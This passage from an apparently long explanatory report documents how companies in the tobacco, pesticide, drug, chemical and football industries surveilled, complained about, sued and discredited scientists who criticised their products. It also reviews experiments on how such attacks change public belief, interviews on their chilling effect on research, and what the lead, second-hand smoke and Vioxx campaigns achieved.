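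Deyo, who was Psaty's colleague and co-author, doesn't give Pfizer's explanation for the fax. The manufacturers had a fair point about the data. The risk was highest with short-acting drugs, some of which doctors were prescribing for high blood pressure although regulators had never approved them for it. But a dean could do little with a warning that a study might be wrong, since any study might be.

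### What the reviews counted

Karen Evans-Reeves and colleagues published the broadest survey of such incidents, *Intimidation against advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food*, in 2024. They searched six databases for work published between 2000 and February 2022, then checked the websites of 29 organisations and the first 100 results from Google and from a news database. Of the 64 sources they included, 41 were peer-reviewed articles and most of the rest were blogs and newspaper stories. Forty covered tobacco, 25 ultra-processed food and only 6 alcohol.

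Half of the sources (32) described public attempts to discredit someone. Fourteen described legal threats or action, 10 surveillance, 9 complaints to authorities and 8 freedom of information requests. Six described violence or threats of violence, including a raid on a Nigerian campaigner's home in which two men died, but nobody has established who was behind any of these incidents.

Of the 32 sources on public attacks, 23 attributed them to third parties with industry links, such as front groups, lobbyists, paid scientists and politicians. Nine described attacks by corporations acting in their own names, sometimes alongside third parties. Another four attributed the attacks only to "the industry".

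These numbers count publications, not incidents, so five articles about one lawsuit add five to the total, while one article about the same kind of attack on ten people adds one. The study by Landman and Glantz is among the 64 sources, so the campaign against Glantz adds to several totals. Newspaper insults are also easier to find than surveillance by a detective. Tobacco probably dominates because courts forced tobacco companies to publish their files. The reviewers excluded the drug industry and included campaigners as well as scientists. They wanted to identify types of intimidation, not measure how common each one is.

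Two earlier comparisons seem to disagree about how widespread personal attacks are. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, sorted 68 publications on eight industries into 19 strategies and found companies monitoring or attacking scientists and scientific organisations in every industry except mining and other extractive industries. They warn that a gap in their table doesn't prove an industry never used a strategy. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared five well-known cases and found attacks on opponents in only two, but attacks on study design in all five.

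The difference is partly due to definitions. Legg and colleagues included surveillance and attacks on organisations in the same category, and they counted an industry if they found one documented example. Together the two studies suggest that many industries have attacked individual scientists at some point, but that disputing the science is more common.

The methods below run roughly from the least to the most open. Few campaigns include all of them, and some begin in the middle.

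### Watching the critic

A company can use surveillance to learn where a critic will speak next, who funds the work and what might embarrass the critic. Companies have ordinary reasons to follow research on their products, and reading a scientist's papers harms nobody, but a file that includes the scientist's family suggests another purpose.

Lighthouse Reports (2024), a non-profit newsroom working with *The Guardian*, *Le Monde* and others, revealed that a Missouri public relations firm called v-Fluence had kept such files on more than 500 people and 3,000 organisations critical of pesticides or genetically modified crops. Jay Byrne, a former communications director at Monsanto, founded the firm in 2001, and its early clients included Monsanto and the pesticide maker Syngenta. About 1,000 people, including agrochemical executives, academics and more than 30 US government officials, could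 read the profiles on a private network called Bonus Eventus. Some told reporters that they had never signed up.

Lighthouse Reports' *Revealed* describes several of the profiles, which included personal details with no bearing on pesticides. The one on an Indiana researcher who studies how pesticides affect babies gave his home address, the approximate value of the house, and the names of his wife and two children. Another scientist's profile mentioned a 33-year-old traffic violation. A London professor's profile described his wife's mental illness and death.

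Byrne said the profiles used publicly available information and that his firm did nothing unethical or illegal. But a scientist's address is much easier to misuse when it appears in a file next to a list of criticisms, for an audience that includes the scientist's opponents. Byrne also denied that v-Fluence had ever held a US government contract. This may be literally true, but Lighthouse Reports' *Defend or be damned* traces a little more than $400,000 from the US Agency for International Development to a food policy institute, which paid v-Fluence for services that included building the network. Syngenta did not answer questions about it. The journalists had a stake in the story, since the network held profiles of Lighthouse Reports and of Carey Gillam, one of the reporters.

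After the exposure, v-Fluence said it was shutting down the profile service, which it called a "stakeholder wiki", according to SEJ's *US-Funded Group Attacking Pesticide Critics Shuts Down After Guardian Probe*. By then, a family with Parkinson's disease had sued Syngenta, Byrne and v-Fluence, alleging that they had suppressed information about the weedkiller paraquat and helped "neutralize" its critics. Byrne and Syngenta denied the allegations, and Syngenta said studies had not shown that paraquat causes Parkinson's.

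Companies can also use personal contacts to watch their critics. One alcohol researcher interviewed for *The ubiquitous experience of alcohol industry involvement in science* said that a former colleague who joined the industry had begun by calling old contacts to ask about researchers who studied it.

### Recruiting or isolating

A company that hires a critic may gain some control over the data and what the critic publishes. If the critic won't cooperate, the company can try to cut off the critic's other funding and opportunities to speak.

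Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying the weedkiller atrazine in the late 1990s with money from its manufacturer, whose agricultural business later became part of Syngenta. He found that atrazine disrupted the sexual development of frogs, left the project after a dispute over the results, and published further experiments independently. In 2014, Rachel Aviv reported in *The New Yorker* on company papers made public through a lawsuit by water suppliers. They included notes in which Syngenta's communications manager listed "discredit Hayes" as a goal and suggested investigating his funding and his wife. The papers also showed that the company paid outside commentators who defended atrazine.

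Goldberg and Vandenberg list Syngenta as having attacked Hayes personally, whether or not it carried out each idea. Syngenta disputed his science and maintained that atrazine was safe at the levels people encounter. In 2007 the EPA concluded that atrazine did not harm frogs' sexual development, relying heavily on studies that Syngenta had funded. In 2010 the company also complained to Berkeley about lewd and taunting emails Hayes had sent to its staff. The complaint had a real basis, but the emails were not evidence about atrazine's effects on frogs.

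The v-Fluence files include a clear example of isolation. In early February 2019, Byrne's newsletter warned members of the network that a conference planned for Nairobi would feature "anti-science critics of conventional agriculture", and it named the sponsors. The next day Margaret Karembu, a Kenyan policymaker on the network, emailed agrochemical employees and US officials that "we need to strategize." Within days the African Development Bank withdrew its funding, calling the conference one-sided.

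Byrne said v-Fluence played no part in this. The bank told Lighthouse Reports that its managers acted after Syngenta contacted them, so the evidence against Syngenta is stronger than the evidence against v-Fluence. A development bank can reasonably refuse to fund a one-sided conference, but here the complaint about balance came from a company that sells pesticides.

### Complaining to an employer or funder

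A company can complain to a scientist's superior, who controls the scientist's job or funding and usually knows less about the research. If the complaint is private, the scientist may never get a chance to answer it. Complaining also takes the company very little money or effort.

SmithKline Beecham, which soon became part of GlaxoSmithKline, used this method in 1999 against John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina, about a year before Merck's calls to Stanford. Buse had told medical audiences that the company's new diabetes drug, Avandia, might harm the heart. A US Senate Finance Committee staff report published in November 2007 quoted internal emails under the heading "Avandia Renegade". In one, the company's head of research planned to call Buse's former department chairman and weighed whether to sue Buse or launch an organised defence of the drug. The call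 took place, and Buse later signed a statement clarifying his views.

GlaxoSmithKline denied trying to silence him and said it had wanted to correct statements it considered inaccurate. A company may correct a speaker it believes is wrong, but GlaxoSmithKline, like Merck in Singh's case, called someone with influence over the critic.

### Alleging bias or misconduct

An allegation forces an institution to act, and how much evidence the accuser needs depends on the institution's procedure. A university has to establish fabrication or something comparable before it finds a scientist guilty of misconduct, while a government panel may remove a member merely because others could doubt the member's impartiality.

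In 2006 the EPA appointed Deborah Rice, a toxicologist working for the state of Maine, to chair a panel reviewing the flame retardant deca. The panel submitted its report in February 2007 (Needleman 2008, *The Case of Deborah Rice*). In May the American Chemistry Council, a trade group, wrote to the agency that Rice might lack the "impartiality and objectivity" her role required. It cited her testimony to the Maine legislature calling for a phase-out of deca. The EPA removed Rice from the panel and deleted her comments from the finished report. The agency said in a notice that it had excluded one reviewer's comments because of "the perception of a potential conflict of interest."

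The trade group had some grounds to object to Rice chairing a neutral review of deca, since she had publicly asked lawmakers to phase it out, and the EPA could have chosen someone else at the start. But Rice had no known financial stake in the chemical, and Congressman John Dingell objected in March 2008 that the trade group seemed to treat expertise on a chemical as a reason for disqualification. He also pointed out that the EPA routinely used reviewers from the chemical industry. The agency could have printed Rice's comments with a note about her testimony. Instead, it deleted them, which prevented readers from checking whether they were biased. Needleman was not a detached narrator, since he was a friend of Rice's and had been through his own misconduct case, but he quotes the notice and discloses the friendship.

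The source of an allegation can be impossible to trace. In 2004 Gretchen LeFever's medical school in Virginia received an anonymous letter accusing her of exaggerating how many children had ADHD diagnoses. By her account in *Shooting the Messenger*, the letter arrived within weeks of when a prominent critic who received income from drug companies wrote that her findings deserved investigation. The school's committee unanimously cleared her that July, after finding an apparent typing error in a published description of a survey question. The timing of the letter is suggestive, but nobody has shown who wrote it or that a company knew about it.

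In other cases the accuser acts openly. Gornall (2009) reports in *Industry attack on academics* that a national drug industry body publicly accused researchers of misconduct after they studied companies' influence on clinical trials.

### Suing, subpoenaing and requesting records

Legal demands can expose errors that a scientist would rather hide, and a company facing a lawsuit needs to see the evidence against it. But responding to these demands takes up the scientist's time even when nothing is wrong. A company with a legal department can usually handle this work more easily than a laboratory can.

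Esther Sternberg, a US government researcher, linked the dietary supplement L-tryptophan to a 1989–90 outbreak of a muscle and blood disorder that killed about 30 people. The manufacturer, Showa Denko, faced $2 billion in claims. Times Higher Education's *Big business is watching you* reports that the company requested large amounts of her unpublished data and that lawyers called her boss. Unpublished data may contain mistakes that researchers are still correcting, and calling her boss went beyond asking for data, although the company had good reason to examine her work closely with that much money at stake. *Nature* judged that the demand "crossed the line from legitimate inquiry to intimidation".

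Companies have also sued campaigners. According to Evans-Reeves and colleagues, soft drink companies sued an Indian group over a report of pesticides in their drinks, then dropped the case because it "won't improve our brand image". A Swiss group lost a libel case over the translated title of its report on a food company.

### Speaking through others

A third party that repeats a company's view makes it seem more widely held than it is. People reasonably give more weight to a doctor or a citizens' group than to a manufacturer defending its own sales.

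The methods can support each other. In New Zealand, a consultant working for several industries used freedom of information requests to gather material on people who advocated regulating tobacco, alcohol and infant formula, then used it in defamatory blog posts. Researchers and campaigners sued him. Evans-Reeves and colleagues report that he admitted running a deliberate, untrue campaign for the people paying him.

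Other third parties believe what they say. After Psaty's talk, Canadian doctors asked authors who had written about calcium channel blockers whether they had financial ties to the manufacturers. Deyo reports that 96 per cent of the authors who supported the drugs had such ties, compared with 44 per cent of those who were neutral or critical. As with the lead industry's grants to Ernhart, the companies may have chosen people who already agreed with them.

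The National Football League used its own medical committee to dispute research on brain disease in players. In 2005 the Pittsburgh pathologist Bennet Omalu and his colleagues reported that the former player Mike Webster's brain showed chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a degenerative disease associated with repeated blows to the head. Three members of the committee wrote to the journal that Omalu's team had misunderstood the disease, and called on them to retract or revise the paper. The journal printed the letter but did not retract the paper.

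The committee's letter disputing Omalu's diagnosis was closer to a rebuttal than most of the other attacks. Committee members signed it and made claims that other pathologists could check, and *The Washington Post* reported in 2020 that other specialists also disputed how Omalu described the disease. But the National Football League had appointed the committee and had a financial interest in whether football caused brain damage. In 2010 Ira Casson, who signed the letter, still told Congress that the evidence did not settle whether professional football caused lasting brain damage. A league vice-president acknowledged a link between football and CTE in 2016.

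### The cases compared

The table covers the best-documented targets. A dash means the accounts above give no clear example of a method, though it may still have been used. Every case except Wigand's and Omalu's includes complaints to an employer, funder or appointing agency, but such complaints leave letters and witnesses, which make these cases easier to document.

| Target | Watching | Recruiting or isolating | Complaint to employer, funder or agency | Alleged bias, error or misconduct | Legal or records demands | Third parties |
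|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needleman (lead) | Claimed by an admirer, without documents | — | Complaint to NIH, passed to his university | Research misconduct | Accusers saw his data through a lawsuit | Law firm; client unknown |
| Glantz (tobacco) | — | — | Pressure on his grant; letter to university president | Misrepresenting data | Lawsuit against his university | Paid scientists, smokers' groups |
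| Wigand (tobacco) | Detectives | — | — | 500-page dossier | Lawsuit for breach of contract, theft and fraud | Detective agency, publicist |
| Singh (Vioxx) | Staff tracked his talks | Paid to speak, then dropped | Call to his superior | "Anti-Vioxx" bias | — | — |
| Psaty (blood pressure drugs) | — | — | Fax and calls to deans | Work might be wrong | Public-records request | Letter sponsored by Bayer |
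| Hayes (atrazine) | Investigation proposed in notes | Company funded his early work | Complaint to Berkeley about emails | Unreliable science | — | Paid commentators |
| Buse (Avandia) | — | — | Call to former chairman | Inaccurate statements | Lawsuit considered | — |
| Omalu (American football) | — | — | — | Misunderstanding the disease | — | League's medical committee |
| Rice (deca) | — | Removed from panel | Letter to the EPA | Lack of impartiality | — | Trade group |
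| Pesticide critics (v-Fluence) | Profiles of more than 500 people | Nairobi conference lost funding | Syngenta contacted a conference funder | "Anti-science" | — | Public relations firm |

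## Do personal attacks change what people believe and what scientists study?

A campaign against a scientist can make people stop believing the scientist's finding. It can also make the scientist, or colleagues who see it, stop doing the research. Psychologists have tested the effect on belief in experiments, while most of the evidence for the effect on research comes from interviews.

### A conflict of interest compared with a flawed study

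Barnes and colleagues ran the experiment with the fictional Dr. Martinez and his foot powder twice, first with 439 psychology students and then with 199 adults from across the United States. Each person read 24 short scientific claims, twelve of which were there only to hide the purpose of the experiment. Of the other twelve, six appeared alone and six came with a sentence that criticised the study, the scientist or both. The researchers made up the claims or chose obscure ones so that nobody would already have an opinion about them.

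Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The researchers told them to judge whether the claim was true, not what they thought of the scientist. They compared each rating with the average for the same claim when it appeared alone. If that average was 3 and someone who had read an attack chose 4, the shift was −1. The table gives the average shifts, and a larger negative number means that the sentence reduced support for the claim more.

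| Extra sentence | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| The scientist's degree came from a weak university | −0.07 | −0.07 |

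None of the differences among the first four rows was statistically significant, so the table doesn't show that old fabrication hurts a claim more than new fabrication. A conflict of interest changed readers' views about as much as a real flaw in the study did. The remarks about sloppiness and a weak degree had no clear effect. Barnes and colleagues had wrongly expected the attacks on the data to work best.

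Anyone who wants to discredit a study can look up a scientist's financial ties much more easily than they can find a real flaw in the work. Finding a flaw takes expertise and time, and there may be no serious one, whereas most scientists have taken money from somebody.

It was reasonable for participants to care about the money, since they had only Martinez's word to go on. It is harder to explain why the flaw didn't count for more. A study without a control group can't support the claim at all, whereas a paid consultant may still have done good work. Some participants may not have understood why a control group matters, though Barnes and colleagues doubt this because other experiments have found that even adolescents can spot such flaws. They suggest that a single attack may destroy most of people's trust in a scientist, so a worse one can do little further damage. When a claim is unfamiliar,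 the scientist's word is almost the only reason to believe it, and a shift of 0.6 or 0.7 may be about as much as Martinez's word had added to participants' belief.

The experiment also can't fully separate attacks on honesty from attacks on competence, because the attacks on honesty came with better evidence. The sentences about fabrication said that investigators from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, had found that Martinez made up data. The sentence about sloppiness only repeated gossip that many researchers in his field "feel" he is sloppy. Few corporate campaigns have evidence as strong as an official finding of fabrication, and Needleman's accusers never got one.

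Martinez also had good news about a product, and his money came from the company that would profit from it. A scientist who warns of a danger is usually accused of something else, such as working for plaintiffs or a competitor. People may react differently to that accusation, especially if ignoring the warning could hurt them. The participants also gave their ratings immediately and never heard Martinez reply. But similar ratings had predicted which prescription drug people chose in an earlier experiment, so the participants probably meant their answers.

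### When people already have an opinion

Newer experiments with familiar subjects have found weaker effects. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Attacking science on social media*, showed 144 people, mostly German students, mock Facebook posts about studies of vaccines, genetically modified food, homeopathy and crime by refugees. A comment under each post dismissed the study, claiming that the researchers were incompetent, that they had a conflict of interest, that the methods were unsuitable, or that the subject was too complex for firm claims. In a follow-up with 160 people, the commenters were scientists with "Dr." before their names.

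The type of comment did not affect how far people agreed with the claim, which depended much more on their existing opinions. Comments about motives produced the lowest ratings of the researchers' integrity, although only some of the differences from the other comments were statistically significant. Comments about motives could apparently lower readers' opinion of a scientist's honesty without making them doubt the claim any more than the other comments did.

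But every participant saw a critical comment under every post, so the design can't establish whether all four comments lowered agreement by the same amount or none lowered it at all. If they all lowered it equally, the result would be fairly close to the one with the foot powder. Gierth and Bromme also point out that their attacks were commenters' opinions, while Barnes and colleagues presented theirs as facts.

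When the commenters were scientists, the comment about complexity hurt the claim's credibility most, though its effect differed significantly only from that of the comment about incompetence. The complexity comment wasn't a personal attack, and a company could make it about almost any study of a health risk.

In *How Politicians' Attacks on Science Communication Influence Public Perceptions*, Egelhofer (2023) showed 548 Austrians the Twitter page of a fictional politician, which linked to news stories about two studies, one on the emissions of electric cars and the other on women as leaders. Some participants saw the politician add remarks such as "it is hardly news that scientists lie". Others saw similar remarks about journalists, and one group saw no attack.

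The attacks on scientists had no significant effect on trust in scientists, which averaged 4.87 on a seven-point scale with the attacks and 4.95 without them. The attacks on scientists and journalists together also had no significant overall effect on belief in either study. They may have lowered belief among people who strongly distrusted elites, but that result was borderline and the sample was small for testing it. The clearest effect was on the politician, whose average trustworthiness rating fell from 3.71 to 3.05, although readers who strongly distrusted elites trusted the politician more.

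Egelhofer measured trust in scientists in general, and notes that trust in a single scientist may be easier to damage. Corporate campaigns usually target one scientist. Someone who has never heard of Deborah Rice or the flame retardant deca is in much the same position as someone reading about Martinez and his foot powder. Attacks probably work best when people know little about the subject and the damaging information seems to come from a neutral source, which would help explain why companies so often used third parties. This is still a guess, because none of these experiments showed people a company attacking a scientist who had warned about its product.

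The experiments also tested ordinary readers, while many of the campaigns targeted deans, editors and politicians who control budgets, who may respond differently. Barnes and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Wolters and others, in which scientists cared much more about a researcher's methods than about who funded the work. That is encouraging for scientists who answer to an expert editor, but less so for those whose dean works in another field and has heard from a major donor.

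### Does a correction undo the damage?

Martinez never got to clear his name, but other experiments have tested what happens when someone withdraws or corrects an accusation. These experiments were about politicians or strangers, not scientists. *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (2024) describes research using mock social media posts about fictional candidates. After an accusation was corrected, people still rated the candidate lower than candidates who had never been accused. The effect appeared both immediately and after delays of up to two days.

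Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, found the opposite, that a retracted allegation did not keep influencing the opinions people gave of the accused person. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn’t he?*, discuss four experiments that also found no lasting influence, but they suspected that the method of collecting ratings had hidden an effect. They ran three more experiments and called the evidence mixed.

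One possible reason for the disagreement is that people keep believing a withdrawn accusation when it fits everything else they have heard about the person. If so, a company could do more lasting harm with several accusations that fit together than with one dramatic charge. A reader who has heard for months that a scientist is a publicity-seeking zealot may still find it easy to believe that the scientist distorted the data, even after an inquiry clears the scientist.

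The experiments probably make corrections look more effective than they are in practice. Participants saw the correction soon after the accusation, and it was presumably clear. In real cases, many people who hear an accusation never learn how it was resolved. The outcome can also be hard to interpret, as it was in Needleman's case even for the editor who published his account.

### Warning people in advance

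If corrections come too late for some people, a warning beforehand might help. One version, which psychologists call inoculation or "prebunking", involves telling people that a misleading argument is coming and explaining what is wrong with it. *Effective Science Communication and Countering Misinformation*, a University of Zurich resource, quotes reviews that found inoculation effective on many topics, and says that even a simple warning can make people rely less on misinformation later. But this research is mostly about false claims, and an attack on a scientist may consist of true but irrelevant statements.

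Before publishing a study of a food additive, a scientist could disclose every grant and every appearance as a paid witness, release the data and tell readers which checks would reveal a mistake. A company could then mention the grants, but it couldn't present them as hidden. Similarly, Gierth and Bromme suggest naming the funding source in the social media post itself when the subject is one where people worry about the influence of money.

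Warning people that the company will attack the author carries a risk. Like a personal attack, the warning casts doubt on someone's motives, so it may lead people to dismiss the company's statisticians even when they are right. A good test would give everyone the same warning, then show half of them a personal attack and the other half a sound criticism of the method. The warning should weaken the personal attack but not the criticism. If it weakened both, it would protect the author from correction.

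### What attacks do to the researchers

Attacks can slow research even if nobody believes them. *The ubiquitous experience of alcohol industry involvement in science* reports interviews with 14 senior alcohol researchers who had never worked with the industry. Seven described treatment that went beyond monitoring, such as complaints to funders or universities, and six of those seven had studied the industry itself.

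Some of the lost time went into answering criticism. One interviewee described receiving a long letter about a study early on, from someone who clearly had scientific training. The researcher began a careful reply defending each decision in the analysis. Senior colleagues said not to worry too much, because the industry wrote to them about everything they published. Companies have the right to send such letters, and some letters showed expertise, but a young researcher can't easily tell which ones are worth spending a week on.

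Three of the researchers had received legal threats. One got a lawyer's letter the day after being rude about an alcohol company in a newspaper. Another described a dispute in which all the lawyers agreed that nothing in the research was defamatory, but the institutions were still cautious because they might have to pay to defend it in court. In that situation, a threat without merit can work if winning the case would cost more than the institution wants to spend.

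The tobacco control advocates and researchers who spoke to Matthes and colleagues reacted in very different ways. Some gave up projects. One team stopped after hearing that it was under surveillance, because its leaders didn't think they could keep people safe. Others moved to different regions or subjects. One advocate said that nobody follows you or tries to read your email when you work on malaria or HIV.

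More often, people stayed in the field and became more careful. One participant called self-censorship "actually quite normal in tobacco control." A researcher who had information about companies' conduct kept it private, saying, "I don't have skills to protect myself and my family." Others asked lawyers to review their papers or tried to read their own work as the industry would. Such caution can improve a paper, but it can also lead an author to leave out a sound result, which readers of the published version can't detect.

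Many carried on. One advocate who received a threatening call and suspected surveillance continued as planned and said that "nothing happened". Others complained to the police, went to court or showed officials why an accusation was false. Some publicized the threats they received because they thought this would make a physical attack less likely. Participants disagreed about whether this was wise, since publicity can also give the attackers a bigger audience.

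One participant kept working because senior colleagues had offered their backing, while another thought about leaving the field after colleagues didn't take the problem seriously. In one case, after someone threatened an investigator and stole the investigator's computer, the funder said the team no longer had to publish the work. The decision was humane, but it probably also gave whoever was responsible for the threat and theft what they wanted. The interviews don't establish who that was.

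### The studies nobody started

A chilling effect occurs when an attack on one researcher discourages others who see it. One of the alcohol researchers used the phrase to explain why companies contact funders. The interviews make such an effect plausible, but they can't show how large it is.

Both groups of interviewees were unusual. Matthes and colleagues found participants through their own networks, and people who had been through something frightening may have been more likely to volunteer, which would make intimidation look more common than it is. The alcohol researchers were senior people who had stayed in the field, and leaving out anyone who had quit early would make the damage look smaller than it was. Matthes and colleagues also mention an earlier survey in which over two thirds of respondents said that they or a colleague had experienced intimidation, but several respondents could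 have been thinking of the same colleague.

Research that nobody began is the hardest to count. When somebody stops a study already under way, at least the staff and the funder know. The alcohol paper says industry interference shut down a Canadian study of cancer warning labels on alcohol containers. A doctoral student who heard about that and chose another subject would leave no such record. The student might not even attribute the choice to fear, since there are always other reasons to prefer an easier topic.

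Researchers could estimate the effect indirectly by comparing work on two similar chemicals. Suppose scientists start 40 projects a year on one chemical, and the number drops to 30 after its manufacturer publicly attacks one of those scientists. Over the same period, projects on the other chemical, whose manufacturer attacked nobody, drop from 40 to 36. The attack could then explain six of the ten missing projects, since the other four might have disappeared anyway. This works only if the two fields are otherwise alike, and they may not be, because attacks tend to happen in fields that are already controversial. Some scientists might also have dropped the subject because the criticism was correct and the original finding no longer looked promising.

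## Did the campaigns fail, and what did they achieve first?

The scientists' main findings on lead, second-hand smoke and Vioxx held up, so in one sense the campaigns failed. But a company that attacks a critic may care less about who is proved right in twenty years than about what it can sell until then. A campaign that fails to suppress a finding can still delay safety measures by years, cost the company little or end a scientist's career.

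| | Lead | Second-hand smoke | Vioxx |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding | Confirmed, with harm at lower doses than first thought | Confirmed by US and international health bodies | Confirmed by Merck's own trial, but the size of the risk is disputed |
| Time to protection | First US health limit on leaded petrol 1973, Needleman's study 1979, US ban 1996 | Hirayama's study 1981, California's workplace law 1995, still no federal workplace rule | Trial results March 2000, new label April 2002, withdrawal September 2004 |
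| What companies paid | $63 million at Midvale, $305 million over paint in California | About $206 billion to 46 states over 25 years | $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims, $950 million to governments |
| The scientists | Needleman cleared after two and a half years, kept his post | Glantz kept his post and his grant, Fischer resigned | Singh lost lectures, and the threats stopped in 2001 |

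No company paid any of this money for attacking a scientist. The lead companies paid for polluted land and old paint, the tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, and Merck for heart attacks, strokes and unlawful marketing.

### Lead

Other researchers kept finding what Needleman had found in 1979. In 1994 Stuart Pocock and colleagues reviewed the evidence in the *BMJ* and concluded that children with 20 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood scored one or two IQ points lower than children with 10. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children from seven international studies. IQ scores were 3.9 points lower at 10 micrograms than at 2.4, and another 1.9 points lower at 20. The first few micrograms, which doctors had once ignored, seemed to do the most damage. Needleman was one of Lanphear's co-authors, so the analysis was not entirely independent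 of him, but it also included Cleveland children whom Ernhart, his accuser, had studied.

It is harder to say how much the complaint against Needleman delayed. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson drafted the EPA's first health limit on lead in petrol. Their account, *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, says the oil and lead industries had blocked such limits for 50 years. Industry representatives met the agency's head to try to discredit Bridbord, and a lobbyist offered Hanson a better-paid job. The EPA still issued the rule in December 1973, after an environmental group persuaded a court to give the agency 30 days to decide.

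Car design also helped, because lead ruins catalytic converters and new cars therefore needed lead-free petrol regardless of the findings about children. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Bridbord and Hanson report that the share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98 per cent between the late 1970s and 1999–2002.

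Most of the lead had already gone from American petrol when Scarr and Ernhart complained about Needleman in 1991. That October, the month Needleman's dean told him about the complaint, the Centers for Disease Control lowered the blood lead level at which it advised action from 25 micrograms to 10. The complaint came too late to hold back federal policy, but it may have been more useful to companies in court, where they were still fighting over old pollution. A California lawsuit over lead paint began in 2000 and ended in 2019, when three companies agreed to pay $305 million.

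### Second-hand smoke

The US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded in 1986, five years after Hirayama's study, that second-hand smoke causes disease. The EPA went further in 1992 and classed it as a human carcinogen. According to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, some of the industry's criticisms of the EPA's draft were valid, and the agency improved its report in response, but the number of comments probably delayed publication. The companies then sued, and in 1998 a federal court ruled for them on procedural grounds. A higher court threw out that ruling in 2002.

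Also in 1998, the World Health Organization's cancer agency published a large European study that found 16 per cent more lung cancer among non-smokers married to smokers and 17 per cent more among those exposed at work. Neither increase was statistically significant on its own, as the industry quickly pointed out, but both were consistent with earlier studies. Glantz and Parmley's estimate of 37,000 American heart deaths a year has also held up. In 2014 the Surgeon General put the number at nearly 34,000, by which time far fewer Americans were breathing other people's smoke.

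The 1998 settlement with 46 states closed the Tobacco Institute, banned cartoons in cigarette advertising and made the companies' internal files public. The companies passed much of the cost on to smokers by raising prices. In August 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades, including about second-hand smoke. An appeals court had already decided that the government could not take back past profits, so she mainly ordered the companies to publish corrections. After years of appeals, the first corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017.

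Bero quotes notes from a 1988 tobacco industry meeting in London that describe a plan for teams of scientists around the world who would "keep the controversy alive". The industry did fairly well by that standard. The federal workplace safety agency proposed a rule on indoor smoke in 1994 and dropped it in 2001, which left regulation to states and cities.

### Vioxx in the courts

Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after patients taking it in the APPROVe trial had more heart attacks and strokes than patients on a placebo. The trial was testing whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. PBS (2004) quoted Merck's chief executive, Gilmartin, as saying that withdrawal "best serves the interests of patients", and put worldwide sales of Vioxx at $2.5 billion in 2003.

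An analyst soon predicted that the withdrawal could cost Merck as much as $18 billion over ten years, as KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks* reported. The actual payments were much smaller. In November 2007, after winning most of the cases that reached juries, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims, without admitting fault. In 2011 it agreed to pay $950 million to the federal and state governments and to plead guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. Together the two sums equal about 28 months of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate, and the drug had stayed on sale for 54 months after Merck received the VIGOR results. This comparison does not show that the delay was profitable, because it uses sales rather than profits and omits Merck's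 heavy spending on lawyers, but the penalties did not obviously make the delay unprofitable.

The Australian lawsuit in which a court heard the emails about neutralising doctors ended in Merck's favour. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Merck Sharp & Dohme (Australia) Pty Ltd v Peterson* (2011), Graeme Peterson began taking Vioxx for back pain in May 2001 and had a heart attack in December 2003. The trial judge initially awarded him A$330,465 in 2010, finding that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack and was therefore unfit for the safe relief of arthritis pain.

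Even that victory was partial. The trial judge dismissed the claims against the American parent company and decided that its Australian subsidiary had no reason to know of the increased risk until September 2004. He did find that the subsidiary should have written to Peterson's doctor about a "worrisome and important signal" of possible risk. But the doctor testified that he'd had the information he needed and would have prescribed Vioxx anyway.

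In October 2011 three appeal judges set the award aside and dismissed the case. Peterson had to show that he probably would not have had the heart attack without Vioxx. If a drug doubles the risk, about half of the users who have heart attacks would have had one anyway, so the chance that the drug caused a typical user's heart attack is one half, and the law requires more than that. In general, if the drug multiplies the risk by R, the chance is (R − 1)/R. The heart attack rates in APPROVe were 0.69 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.27 on placebo, which would put the chance at about 61 per cent. But those rates came from only 30 heart attacks, and Peterson's experts had written in a joint report that the drug roughly doubled his risk.

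Peterson was also an atypical user. He was obese, had high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats, and used to smoke. The cardiologists put his chance of a heart attack within five years at 20 to 25 per cent without Vioxx, and the appeal judges thought he might have been among the one in four who would have had one anyway. They accepted that Vioxx was "quite possibly" necessary for his heart attack, but thought any stronger conclusion would be conjecture. They added that a patient with no other likely cause might still win. Evidence of how Merck had treated its critics, such as an email about discrediting a doctor, made no difference to this question because it did not show what blocked Peterson's artery.

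### What the delay may have cost

David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, produced the best-known estimates of the harm from Vioxx. In a memo the agency published in November 2004, he estimated that the drug had contributed to 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003. He based this on about 92.8 million prescriptions and a comparison with people who took Celebrex (PNHP, *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks*, 2004). Two weeks later he told the Senate that this number was "extremely conservative" and gave a range of 88,000 to 139,000 (Graham, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, 2004).

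The larger estimate uses the risks from Merck's own trials. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, list the assumptions:

- American pharmacies dispensed 106.7 million Vioxx prescriptions, 17.6 per cent of them for the high dose.
- The high dose multiplied the risk of a heart attack by 5, and the standard dose by 2.
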